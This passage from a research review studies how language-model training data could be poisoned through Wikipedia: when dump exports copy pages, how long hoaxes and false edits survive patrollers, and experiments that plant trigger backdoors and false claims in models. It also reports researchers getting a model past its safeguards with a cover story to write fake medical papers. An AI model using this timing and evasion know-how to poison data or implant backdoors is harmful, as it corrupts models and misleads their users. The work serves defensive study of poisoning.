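A(a) = (1/N) × Σᵢ [1 − R(tᵢ + a, Hᵢ)] × [1 − late(tᵢ + a, Lᵢ)]

where

- *N* is the number of articles, and the sum runs over all of them
- *tᵢ* is the predicted copying time of article *i*
- *a* is an offset that the attacker adds to every prediction, so that a negative value means editing earlier
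- *Lᵢ* and *Hᵢ* are the earliest and latest times at which the worker could have copied the article
- *R* is the probability that an editor reverts the edit between the time it is made and *Hᵢ*
- *late* is 1 if the attacker edits after *Lᵢ*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the worker copied an article at some point between 14:00 and 14:40. An edit made at 13:50 counts as on time, but it has to last 50 minutes, until 14:40, to succeed. About a third of reverted edits last that long, so this article adds about 0.33 to the sum. An edit made at 14:10 adds nothing, even though the worker may not have copied the article until 14:30. The team assumed the less favourable end of the interval in both cases, which is why they call the result a lower bound.

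They then tried a range of offsets and kept the best one. With that offset, one edit to each article would have left malicious text in 6.5% of the articles in the dump, on average. The chances differ between articles because an edit made after *Lᵢ* is too late to appear in the dump. If each edit that was on time had a one in three chance of lasting, 6.5% overall would mean that only about one edit in five was on time.

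The 6.5% figure is lower than the paper's other figures suggest. If 10% of reverted edits last more than a day, an attacker who edited each page a full day ahead would almost never be too late, and nearly 10% of the edits would still be live when the worker arrived. The best offset should do at least as well. The paper does not give the range of offsets tested, so the reason for the gap is unclear. It is safer to treat 6.5% as a rough, conservative estimate than as the most an attacker could achieve. The comparison also suggests that precise timing matters less than the idea of frontrunning implies, at least for the minority of edits that editors are slow to remove.

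### Other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 of the 39 non-English editions of Wikipedia in Wiki-40B, a dataset for training multilingual models. They left out German, Chinese and Czech because they could not get the dumps for the dates they needed, and Tagalog because it had too few edits to analyse.

| Edition | Share of malicious edits that would get into a dump |
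|---|---|
| English | 6.5% |
| Lowest of the 35 others | 0.95% |
| Median of the 35 others | 8.2% |
| Highest of the 35 others | 25.3% |

Twenty-two of the 35 editions were easier to poison than English. The team attributes this to more predictable copying times, not to less watchful editors. A small edition takes less time to dump, so the time at which any one page is copied can vary less. It also changes less between dumps, so the workers copy at a steadier pace. Some of the larger editions, including Spanish and Italian, were about as easy to poison as English.

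An edition can get a low figure because it has few edits, so a low figure does not show that the edition is safe. The method dates a dump from the edits made around it, and when there are few, the interval between *Lᵢ* and *Hᵢ* is very wide. The formula requires an edit to be made before that interval begins and to last until it ends, which few edits do. Slovak and Slovenian got very low figures for this reason. An attacker might have done just as well there as in Danish, but the public records contained too few edits for the team to show it.

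The revert data are also weaker outside English. The team started from automated reverts and those tagged with English terms, looked for local words meaning "undo" or "revert", and checked samples of the edits that contained them. No one on the team actively contributed to any edition, and they did not expect their word lists to be perfect. Many of the reverts they found came from automated tools, which usually act faster than people, so edits in these languages may survive longer than the study assumed. The finding that smaller editions are often easier to poison is more reliable than any single language's percentage, and it matters most for languages in which Wikipedia supplies much of a model's training text.

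### How far to trust the estimate

Slides for a talk on the work by Carlini and colleagues give the result as "We can poison >5% of English Wikipedia". Taken literally, this would require malicious edits to all of its more than six million articles within about a day. The paper qualifies its figure of 6.5%, which assumes no blocks, rate limits or other defences. The conference committee that accepted the paper still asked for more discussion of whether poisoning would remain feasible at scale.

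The calculation also treats edits as independent. In a real campaign, patrollers who discovered one edit could find and revert all of the account's others. The more pages an attacker needed, the further the true rate would fall below the estimate. The records contain no campaign of this kind, so they can't be used to measure the gap.

The estimate may well be too low for an attacker who wants only a few particular pages, because it allows only one attempt per page. Repeated attempts would raise the chance of success, although they also attract attention. The formula also applies the same distribution of revert times to every article, but an attacker could pick articles that few people watch, where an edit would probably last longer than average.

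The team admit that they "cheat" by choosing the offset with knowledge of the dump they were testing it on, whereas a real attacker would have had to choose it beforehand. They consider this a minor flaw, since an attacker could work out a good offset from more of the earlier dumps. That is reasonable if the dumps keep a steady pace. But in September 2024, after dumps had disrupted Wikipedia's own servers, engineers reduced the number of workers that could run at once on the English Wikipedia, according to a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator. A forecast based on the previous dump could have been very inaccurate for the first run after that change.

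These objections affect the size of the estimate more than the evidence that the weakness exists, which the study draws from public records. The study cannot give a success rate for an actual attack. That rate would depend mostly on how many pages the attacker needed and how quickly editors recognised the edits as malicious.

### What changed in January 2026

On 12 January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation decided to publish the output of a new export system, known internally as Dumps 2, alongside the existing dumps. The same decision ended the mid-month run without notice. Users found out when the run due on 20 January did not start, and one complained in the January entry on Wikimedia Phabricator that this had broken the programs he ran on each new dump.

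The foundation wanted the new system to be more reliable. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* lists the system's aims as guaranteeing a level of service and replacing the old export in XML, the format of the text files, so that it can be switched off. The entry does not mention poisoning.

The old system is still in place. The Wikimedia Foundation's downloads page labels all the old XML dumps as deprecated and directs users to the new exports. However, the engineer in charge wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that the label covers two sets of files, one with the full histories of all pages and one with the current text of all pages, including talk pages. The engineer added that there is no plan to remove the pages-articles file, which contains the current text of articles along with templates and a few other kinds of page. The new system has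 no equivalent file, so anyone who wants only the articles can either use the old file or download the larger new export and discard the rest.

The study's description of the dump may still be largely correct for developers who keep using pages-articles, because none of these entries lists a change to the order in which the old program goes through the pages. The timing is less certain. By September 2025, engineers had moved the old dumps to a different system for running jobs across many servers, according to a comment in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*. The 30-minute forecasts predate that move and the cut in the number of workers, so they are weak evidence of how predictable the old dumps are today.

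### Does the new export have a single cut-off?

The new export reads from a central store, a set of very large tables that hold the text of every public Wikimedia wiki, instead of reading Wikipedia's live database page by page. Whenever someone edits a page, the software sends a notice, and the store uses these notices to stay up to date. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* puts the usual delay at about an hour.

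Because notices sometimes get lost, a daily job compares the store's recent revisions with a copy of the live database and requests any that are missing or wrong. A monthly job does the same for the whole history. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* describes a second table, which contains only the newest revision of each page. The engineers built it partly to feed the export and update it once a day. On the 1st of each month, one job exports the full history from the main table and another exports the current text from the second.

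If the export reads one fixed version of the second table, every page in it has the same cut-off, and the saw-tooth pattern has disappeared. This is plausible because the tables use Apache Iceberg, which lets a job keep reading the version it started with while newer data arrive. But none of the entries confirms that the export works this way or gives a time after which edits no longer count. Each export's folder name has a date but no hour.

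The length of the export jobs is another reason for caution. In a test described in the Wikimedia Phabricator entry on the monthly jobs, the full history of the English Wikipedia took more than 26 hours to export, longer than the interval between daily updates. The 26 largest wikis, which the system exports one at a time, took nearly six days in total. Different wikis may therefore have different cut-offs, even if each wiki has only one.

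The documentation therefore does not establish that the new export has one cut-off time. The assumptions behind the study now stand as follows:

| Assumption in the study | Old pages-articles file | New export |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders know when a dump starts | Holds, but once a month instead of twice | Holds: the jobs run on the 1st |
| The program copies pages from the live site in order of page number | No announced change | No longer holds: the job reads a central store |
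| The pace is steady from one dump to the next | Unmeasured since the system changed | Unmeasured |
| Some bad edits last long enough to get in | Holds | Probably holds, but the time they need to last is unknown |
| A later revert does not alter a finished file | Holds | Holds |

A single cut-off would not be a defence in itself, because an attacker would no longer need to forecast a separate time for each page. But a campaign aimed at many pages would need all its edits live at the same moment instead of spread over a day, which would make it easier for patrollers to notice and for rate limits to stop. The move to monthly dumps gives an attacker 12 chances a year instead of 24, but it also gives developers who want a recent copy fewer to choose from, so each dump is likely to have more users.

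The central store also has faults that the old system did not. If a notice of a revert gets lost, the store will show the vandalised revision as the newest until the daily check repairs it. Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* lists problems that were still open in February 2026, including duplicate entries and doubts about the accuracy of the checks. One engineer asked there whether the store had missed some, possibly all, notices of deleted pages since a change in the software that sends them. If it had, and the checks did not catch the omissions, a hoax article that administrators had deleted could still appear in later exports.

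## How long vandalism and hoaxes survive

Attackers who use frontrunning must predict when a dump will copy the page, because editors remove most bad edits quickly. But an edit that stays up for longer than the gap between two dumps will appear in at least one dump, so an attacker who can write a falsehood that editors overlook for that long doesn't need to time it.

### The chance of being copied without timing

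Suppose the dump program copies a page every *T* days, and someone edits the page at a random moment. The wait until the next copy is equally likely to be any length from zero to *T*. An edit that survives for *S* days gets into the dump if the wait is shorter than *S*. The chance of that is *S*/*T* when *S* is less than *T*, and an edit that survives longer than *T* is certain to get in. One expression covers both cases:

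P(caught) = min(*S*, *T*) ÷ *T*

where min(*S*, *T*) is the smaller of the two numbers. Survival times vary, so the chance for a whole class of edits is the average of min(*S*, *T*), divided by *T*. For dumps 30 days apart, the formula gives these chances:

| Survival time | Chance that a dump catches the edit |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.01% |
| 2.5 hours | 0.35% |
| 2 days | 6.7% |
| More than 30 days | 100% |

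When Wikimedia still ran two dumps a month, the chances in the first three rows were about twice as high.

The average survival time of bad edits depends mostly on the few that last. Suppose editors revert 99 of 100 bad edits after five minutes and overlook the other for a month. A typical edit has almost no chance of reaching a dump, but the dump will still contain about one of the 100, nearly always the overlooked one. The median revert time is therefore a poor guide to how much bad text a dump contains.

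Long survival also helps an attacker because they cannot know which dump a developer will use. If dumps are *T* days apart, an edit that lasts *S* days gets into *S*/*T* of them on average. A falsehood that lasts two years is therefore in about 24 monthly dumps, and a developer who uses any of them will have it.

### What Wikimedia's revert records count

The largest count of survival times comes from xcollazo (2026), a Wikimedia engineer who posted a query and its results on Phabricator in May 2026. The engineer wanted to know how far back a daily job that labels reverted revisions should search. The data, which Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* describes as a history of all Wikimedia wikis since 2001, ran to March 2026. Editors and bots had reverted 467 million of the about 8.06 billion revisions it contained.

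| Time until the revert | Share of reverted revisions |
|---|---|
| Up to 48 hours | 55.1% |
| 48 hours to 7 days | 6.6% |
| 7 to 30 days | 8.4% |
| 30 to 90 days | 6.9% |
| 90 days to a year | 9.5% |
| More than a year | 13.4% |

In 35.4% of cases, the revert came in a later calendar month than the edit. Those edits were live when the month changed, so a program that copied every wiki then would have caught them all. The 35.4% is in effect a direct measurement of the chance that the formula estimates. It is consistent with the shares in the table, which put the average for a 30-day interval between 32% and 43%.

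The query counts identity reverts, not vandalism, so we can't conclude from it that a third of vandalism gets into a monthly dump. In an identity revert, a later revision has exactly the same text as an earlier one, and the query treats every revision in between as reverted. Suppose a page began as a redirect, which forwards readers to another article, and then served as an article for five years before editors restored the redirect. The query counts every edit from those five years as reverted, including the good ones. If two editors fight over a paragraph and keep restoring their own versions, it counts both sides' edits. But it misses corrections in which an editor removes one false sentence and keeps later changes, because the resulting text is new.

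Bots distort the figures further. The 30 wikis with the highest share of reverts in a later month are all Wiktionaries, Wikimedia's dictionaries, with shares from 96% to 99.6%. On the Lao Wiktionary, the revert came in a later month for 246,243 of 247,497 reverted revisions. Bots probably added something to many pages and other bots later removed it, since vandals are unlikely to have made that many edits to a Lao dictionary. The Welsh Wikipedia, a small edition, has almost as many late reverts as the Turkish one, probably for a similar reason. The data also has a fault at its cutoff. More than a million of the English Wikipedia's reverts are dated 1 April 2026, a day after the records should end, although they make up only 1.5% of the edition's late reverts.

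These differences in counting explain why the figures are so unlike those behind the frontrunning estimate. In that estimate's data, 90% of the edits that English Wikipedia editors reverted were gone within a day. Neither set of records includes falsehoods that nobody has reverted, which are the ones that matter to an attacker who wants a false edit to last.

### Hoax articles

Hoax articles are easier to study than false sentences because editors label them before deleting them. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) collected 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted after discussion. They measured the time from patrol, when a trusted editor first checks a new article, to when someone flagged the article as a hoax.

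Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol. Detection then slowed sharply, with 92% flagged within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year. A hoax that had survived its first day had a 90% chance of surviving another day, a 50% chance of surviving another month and an 18% chance of surviving another year.

With these figures, the formula gives a hoax created at a random moment a 4.5% to 6.7% chance of getting into a monthly dump. Most of that chance comes from the 4% of hoaxes that lasted more than a month. The overall chance is close to the 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues estimated for carefully timed edits, though both figures are rough and they describe different kinds of edit. The true chance for hoaxes is somewhat higher, because an article is also live before patrol and after someone flags it. Of the flagged articles, 12% stayed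 up for more than a day before administrators deleted them. During that time they carried a hoax warning, which a corpus builder could look for.

The 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week had few readers. Their median was three views a day, slightly below the 3.5 for genuine articles created on the same days. Kumar and colleagues treat low readership as a sign of low impact, which makes sense for human readers. It doesn't indicate low impact on training data, because a Wikipedia dump includes articles regardless of how many people read them.

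The researchers also compared 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day, with hoaxes that failed at patrol. The successful hoaxes looked more like genuine articles, with a median of 11 links to other articles, compared with 12 for genuine articles and 0 for failed hoaxes. Some hoaxers apparently added mentions to other articles before creating the hoax. About a quarter of the successful hoaxes were first mentioned in another article less than an hour before they appeared, compared with under 5% of genuine articles. Users without accounts added 45% of the first mentions, and the researchers suspect that many of these users were the hoaxers themselves.

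People are poor at spotting hoax articles by appearance. Kumar and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. The volunteers were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that also used the author's editing history and mentions in other articles scored 86% on the same pairs.

The study's main limit is that it started from a list of hoaxes that editors had already found. *seventeen year wikipedia hoax* (2026), a blog post by a Wikipedia editor, describes one that the list could not have contained. In June 2008, someone created a hoax biography of an American composer called Jacob Isaacson, with an invented musical notation and a link to the Fluxus art movement. The blogger nominated it for deletion in February 2026. Wikimedia produced the dumps used for The Pile, Dolma and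 the Common Pile between those dates, while the article was still up.

Kumar and colleagues excluded false sentences in genuine articles from their study because Wikipedia has no way of tagging a single fact as a hoax. Most of the attacks described so far involve that kind of edit. Several people have planted false sentences in genuine articles to learn how long they last.

### False claims planted as tests

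In an early test of Wikipedia, Professor Alexander Halavais added 13 errors to articles, including claims that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years and that *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. Volunteers removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006). However, he had made the edits under a single invented identity, which made them easy to connect.

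In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), the philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to avoid this by spreading his edits so that they were harder to connect. He followed each one for 48 hours. His raw data, published as *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, list 36 false claims in 35 articles, nearly all about philosophers. Editors reverted 15 within two days, typically after about two hours. They marked three more as needing a citation, which left the text on the page, and did nothing about the other 18.

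Even false claims about famous philosophers could survive. Untrue statements about Kant's poetry, Hume's wrestling and a book of verse by Bertrand Russell all lasted the full two days. Editors were better at spotting scandalous claims. They removed one that Hegel had run naked through a foyer chanting the Lord's Prayer and another that John Stuart Mill had kept a series of mistresses. However, a claim that Nietzsche had considered burning his own books for the insurance survived.

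Even with these precautions, the edits were not independent. One editor removed the claims about Hempel, Montaigne and Aquinas in the order in which Magnus had added them, and another removed three others in the same way. Together they made six of the 15 reverts. In *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, a summary of the study, Anderson (2008) adds that editors on vandal patrol fixed 20% to 25% of the claims and that a larger test would probably have provoked a faster and harsher response.

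Two days is too short for a precise estimate of a claim's chance of getting into a monthly dump. Since 21 of the 36 claims were still on the page after 48 hours, the formula gives an average chance of at least 4%. If all 21 had lasted a month, the average chance would be nearly 60%.

Magnus repeated the test 15 years later. In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023), he reports "surprisingly similar results" and calls the original methods crude. In a blog post, *It took me years to write it* (2023), he relays a colleague's remark that Wikipedians had changed their practices in the meantime to address some of the early concerns. If so, the changes had little effect on whether small, plausible falsehoods survived their first two days.

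Gregory Kohs, a long-standing critic of Wikipedia, left his errors in place for longer. He put misinformation into 30 articles, including a story about Ecuadorian students who led hiking tours of the Galápagos in three-piece suits. It lasted for weeks or months in 63% of cases, according to his own summary, reproduced in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015). That is about 19 articles in a small sample chosen by someone who wanted to make a point, so the percentage could easily be quite different for other pages. Still, it shows that the claims that survived two days in Magnus's test would not necessarily have been removed soon after.

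Researchers can find mistakes that editors have missed by checking Wikipedia against outside records, as well as by planting errors. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), Haohan Shi of Northwestern University and colleagues compared Wikipedia's citations with an outside database of scientific papers that journals had withdrawn, which let them see uncorrected citations as well as corrected ones. They found 1,181 citations to retracted papers, about a fifth of which were added after the retraction without any warning to readers. For citations older than the retraction, the median time to a correction was 3.68 years, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026).

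Citations to retracted papers are honest mistakes. Unlike a planted claim, a retraction doesn't change the Wikipedia page, so patrollers get no signal to check it. They have similarly little to prompt them to check a falsehood that has survived its first day.

### How patrolling works and what it misses

Across the evidence above, removal is fast at first, and then very little is removed. This pattern follows from the way volunteers check edits. On a single day in March 2026, the English Wikipedia received 174,012 edits, or about two every second, according to the query by xcollazo. Volunteers cannot check the facts in all of them, so a series of quick checks has to catch the worst.

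A bot called ClueBot NG acts first. It scores each new edit with a model trained on edits that people had labelled as vandalism or not, and reverts those that score above a threshold, usually within seconds. Its operators set the threshold so that the bot would revert no more than about one good edit in 1,000, and estimated that it caught about 40% of vandalism at that setting. The bot judges features such as wording and the editor's record, so it is good at catching insults and gibberish, but it cannot check whether a plausible claim about a person's life is true.

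Human patrollers then review recent changes, often with tools that list the most suspicious edits first. They usually see only the difference between the old and new text and decide within moments. An edit that passes soon moves down the list, and few patrollers go back to it.

New articles go through a separate queue. In the period that Kumar and colleagues studied, patrollers checked 80% of them within an hour, but the queue has since slowed. By 2022, 750 to 1,000 articles were arriving every day and reviewers had a large backlog. In a plea for help, MB, Novem Linguae and Kudpung (2022), who had all coordinated the work, attributed a slight fall in the backlog to one reviewer who had returned after burning out. A hoax may now wait longer for its first check than the 2016 figures suggest.

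After that, a page depends on people who have it on their watchlists. This works well for popular subjects, where an edit may appear on hundreds of lists, but nobody has to watch any particular page, and some watchers have stopped editing. Wikipedia hides the exact number of watchers when a page has fewer than 30, so that vandals cannot look for neglected pages. An attacker can still guess which pages are neglected, because an obscure article that nobody has improved for years probably has few active watchers.

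Administrators can protect a page to keep newcomers from editing it, but they usually do so after vandals have already attacked it. They also protect pages that vandals are very likely to attack, such as those on heads of state. They leave most articles open because newcomers do much useful work there. Wikipedia can also hold newcomers' edits until someone approves them, but the English edition does this on few pages. The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, published an argument that on pages without experienced editors, falsified information "can and indeed does slide right through".

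The edits most likely to survive are therefore modest in tone, match the style of the page and sit in an article that few people watch. A footnote also helps, particularly if it cites a book or a foreign-language source that patrollers cannot quickly check. Vandalism by someone else can expose such an edit by drawing attention to the page. Magnus's false claim about Hume went unnoticed for almost 52 hours, until a stranger added obscenities to the article. The editor who removed them also noticed the claim and marked it within two minutes.

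Sometimes publications repeat a false claim from Wikipedia and are then cited as sources for it. In 2008, a 17-year-old student added a private joke to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, saying it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". The phrase stayed for six years. Newspapers, hundreds of websites and books from university presses repeated it, and an editor then cited one of the newspapers in the Wikipedia article as evidence. A patroller who checked the footnote would then have found that it supported the claim. A developer whose copy of Wikipedia lacked the nickname would still have collected it from the rest of the web.

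The Zhemao hoaxes combined most of these advantages. A Chinese Wikipedia user called Zhemao wrote more than 200 articles on medieval Russia that mixed real history with inventions, including a great silver mine at Kashin and the wars fought around it. Few editors of the Chinese edition could read the Russian sources that the articles cited. The articles also linked to one another, so they seemed to confirm each other. A novelist looking for ideas discovered the fraud in June 2022. The Chinese Wikipedia has thousands of active editors, but it lacked people who knew this subject, and a large edition can lack them as easily as a small one.

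### Machine-written articles

Zhemao spent years producing those articles, but a language model can now write one in seconds. Kumar and colleagues found that neat formatting and plenty of links helped hoaxes pass as genuine, and models can easily produce both. However, machine-written text can have telltale signs. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review of 2025 by a non-profit that helps students and academics write for Wikipedia, mentions bold words and bulleted lists in odd places.

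The organisation ran all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 through Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text, and it flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month checking those articles by hand, and more than two-thirds failed. A typical failure was a plausible sentence with a footnote to a real and relevant source that did not contain the information. The writers were students and scholars, not hoaxers, but they made the type of error that patrollers are worst at catching, because an editor who only confirms that the source exists will approve the sentence.

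The check also took a lot of labour. A handful of people needed a month for 178 articles, while in 2022 the English Wikipedia received at least four times that many every day. Pangram reduced the work by narrowing down which articles people had to read, but it would have missed false text that a person wrote or that it did not recognise as AI-generated.

The Signpost (2024) also reproduced an example of deliberate use from research on AI-written articles. One user created three such articles in a single day. The same user changed the result of a "War in Dibra" from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", removed important text, and an hour later created an article on an "Uprising in Dibra", which moderators have since deleted. Kumar and colleagues had suspected human hoaxers of the same tactic, editing an existing page to support a new one.

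Some of the sources that Wikipedia cites are now AI-generated too. Next, a French technology news site, has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). Many of those references may support true statements. But an attacker can generate a news article as easily as an encyclopedia entry and cite it, so a patroller who opens the footnote will find what looks like independent confirmation.

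The English Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles. In IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), the volunteer Ellia Lebleu discusses the ban, unreliable citations and the changing methods of detection. A ban saves editors time because they can delete suspicious text without first proving it false. None of this work has measured how long machine-written falsehoods survive. The best available figures are still those for human hoaxes, which date from before anyone could produce convincing articles in bulk.

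### Editions with few editors

All of these defences need people, and many of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions have only a handful of regular editors. ClueBot NG works on the English edition. The Wikimedia Foundation has offered other editions a similar tool, Automoderator, since 2024, but each community must choose to use it and set it up. In a small edition, an edit may go unchecked by bots and patrollers on its first day, which is when the English Wikipedia catches nearly all the bad edits it finds.

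The best-known failures were not malicious. In 2020, readers learned that an American teenager who barely knew Scots had written more than 20,000 articles for the Scots Wikipedia over several years, largely in English with altered spelling. The edition had too few fluent speakers to notice or object effectively. A model trained on those pages would have learned invented Scots, and because there is little other Scots text online, later good examples might not outweigh it.

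Translation software can spread such problems quickly. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI. Some translations had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences, and others contained paragraphs based on unrelated material. Editors caught these cases, but checking a translation requires someone who reads both languages, and small language editions have few such people.

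Correcting one language edition of Wikipedia does not automatically correct the others. According to a study of tables in different editions, quoted in The Signpost (2025), volunteers write and update each edition independently, which results in factual inconsistencies. When administrators delete a hoax from the English Wikipedia, a translated version can therefore remain in another edition until someone there finds it. A corpus builder who uses every edition, as the K2 Team did, would collect the translation along with the cleaned English text.

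No study has planted false claims across small Wikipedia editions, where the ethical objection is stronger because a few volunteers would have to clean up. Revert records are little help because bots account for so much of the activity, and a low revert count can mean either that there was little vandalism or that nobody was checking edits.

In 2025, Wikimedia's language committee agreed to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Its only administrator had requested the closure because people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all its articles, often with machine translation that produced nonsense.

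## Training experiments with poisoned documents

Researchers measure how much poisoned text it takes to change a model by adding a known amount to a training corpus and comparing the resulting model with one trained on clean text. Most of these experiments plant a trigger, a phrase meant to set off a particular behavior, and a few plant a false claim. Results for triggers don't apply to false claims, because a made-up trigger appears only in the poisoned text, whereas the corpus usually contains correct statements that contradict a false claim.

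### Planting a trigger

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo models. A full OLMo training run is about 20 times as long. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens came from poisoned documents placed at random positions. The team then fine-tuned each model into a chatbot by training it further on example answers and on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

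The poisoned chatbots produced gibberish up to 100% of the time when the prompt contained a gibberish trigger, and otherwise wrote as fluently as clean models. Another trigger made a model repeat its prompt, which an attacker could use to steal a company's confidential instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this trigger extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written attack on clean models did, but in the smallest model it extracted less.

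A jailbreak trigger, meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, failed. In their 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety training had overwritten this backdoor. In the version published in 2025, they instead say the models never reliably learned to answer harmful questions coherently, even before safety training. The failure is therefore not evidence that post-training removes backdoors, and the team thinks a higher dose of poisoned documents might succeed.

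The team also tried smaller doses of the gibberish attack. A dose of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or 1 million of 100 billion tokens. The team does not report the same success at 0.0001%.

Souly and colleagues argue against measuring poison as a percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team trained 72 models in total, including repeats and extra runs of the two smaller sizes on half or twice as much text.

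The researchers scored the attack by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output, a number that grows as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The larger models' extra clean text made little difference, probably because it never contained the trigger and so did not contradict what the models had learned about the trigger.

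The team found the same pattern with the trigger that switches a model from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on so far, whatever their share.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an existing chatbot, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. They fitted this formula to the results:

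success rate = 0.86 ÷ *n*ᵉ, where *e* = 0.86ᵇ

Here *n* is the total number of training examples and *b* is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and only about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same data.

### How constant is the number?

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the effect of poisoning depends on more than the number of poisoned documents. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments on OLMo-style models of four sizes, with a gibberish attack and a switch from English to French. The fitted relation between dose and effect changed during training, so a model's sensitivity to poison depended on both its size and how far its training had progressed.

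*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) examines fine-tuning with poisoned examples that lead a model to answer "Michael" in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest success rate in each run was between 42% and 62%, even with up to 400,000 clean examples. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean examples lowered the rate once there was less than one poisoned example per batch on average (a batch is the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment). With 100,000 clean examples, the model Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Some clean text may help an attacker, because another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, had a success rate of 0% after training on 15,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones.

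The threshold of one poisoned example per batch can't be a general rule for pretraining. Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor from data with only about one poisoned document per billion tokens, so nearly all its batches contained none. But both papers are reasons for caution about much longer runs. Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly 140 times as many as that model. In a run of that length, 250 documents would be about 144 billion tokens apart, and no published experiment has shown that they would still be enough to implant a backdoor.

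### What survives post-training

Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents applies only to base models, because they did not turn their gibberish models into chatbots. They did test how further training affected the language-switch backdoor in Pythia. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it, and then fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers cut its success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened it without removing it.

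This treatment was unusually well targeted because its examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. Ordinary safety training does something similar against a backdoor that makes a model comply with dangerous requests, since it teaches the model to refuse them. It has no comparable examples for a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a code word, which may be why that attack survived post-training in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

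Zhang and colleagues also wrote each poisoned document as a conversation between a user and an assistant, in the format of one of five existing models. Patrollers would probably remove such a conversation from an encyclopedia article because it would look out of place. Poison written as ordinary prose may have less effect on a fine-tuned model. When Graf and colleagues planted preferences without labels for speakers or questions, the effect was strong in their largest base model but disappeared after fine-tuning.

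All these chatbots are small and had short post-training by current standards, and it is unclear whether this makes the results overstate or understate the effect of poisoning. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and others in which larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor through safety training, but Hubinger's team had planted the backdoor after pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that earlier studies measured only what chatbots write, and examines whether poisoned pretraining text can make an AI agent take a harmful action even after all its later training.

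### Planting a claim

In the fourth attack by Zhang and colleagues, the poisoned documents contained no trigger. The team chose 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For the factual comparisons, they always planted the wrong answer. They had a language model write 50 questions about each comparison, used 40 in training, and kept 10 for testing. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative.

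After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. This is the most direct evidence that poisoned text can outweigh correct text, because a large web corpus contains many statements that Everest is the highest mountain. But the dose was large, with 100 million tokens shared among 100 comparisons, or about a million for each false claim. The test also measured which of two sentences was more probable, and a model can shift towards a false answer by that measure without stating it to a user.

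In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted misinformation in the form of whole articles. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 50,000 fake medical papers, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. To get past its safeguards, they told it that the articles would help to combat misinformation. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on The Pile, replacing 0.5% or 1% of the text with these articles. People reviewed hundreds of passages the models wrote on medical topics.

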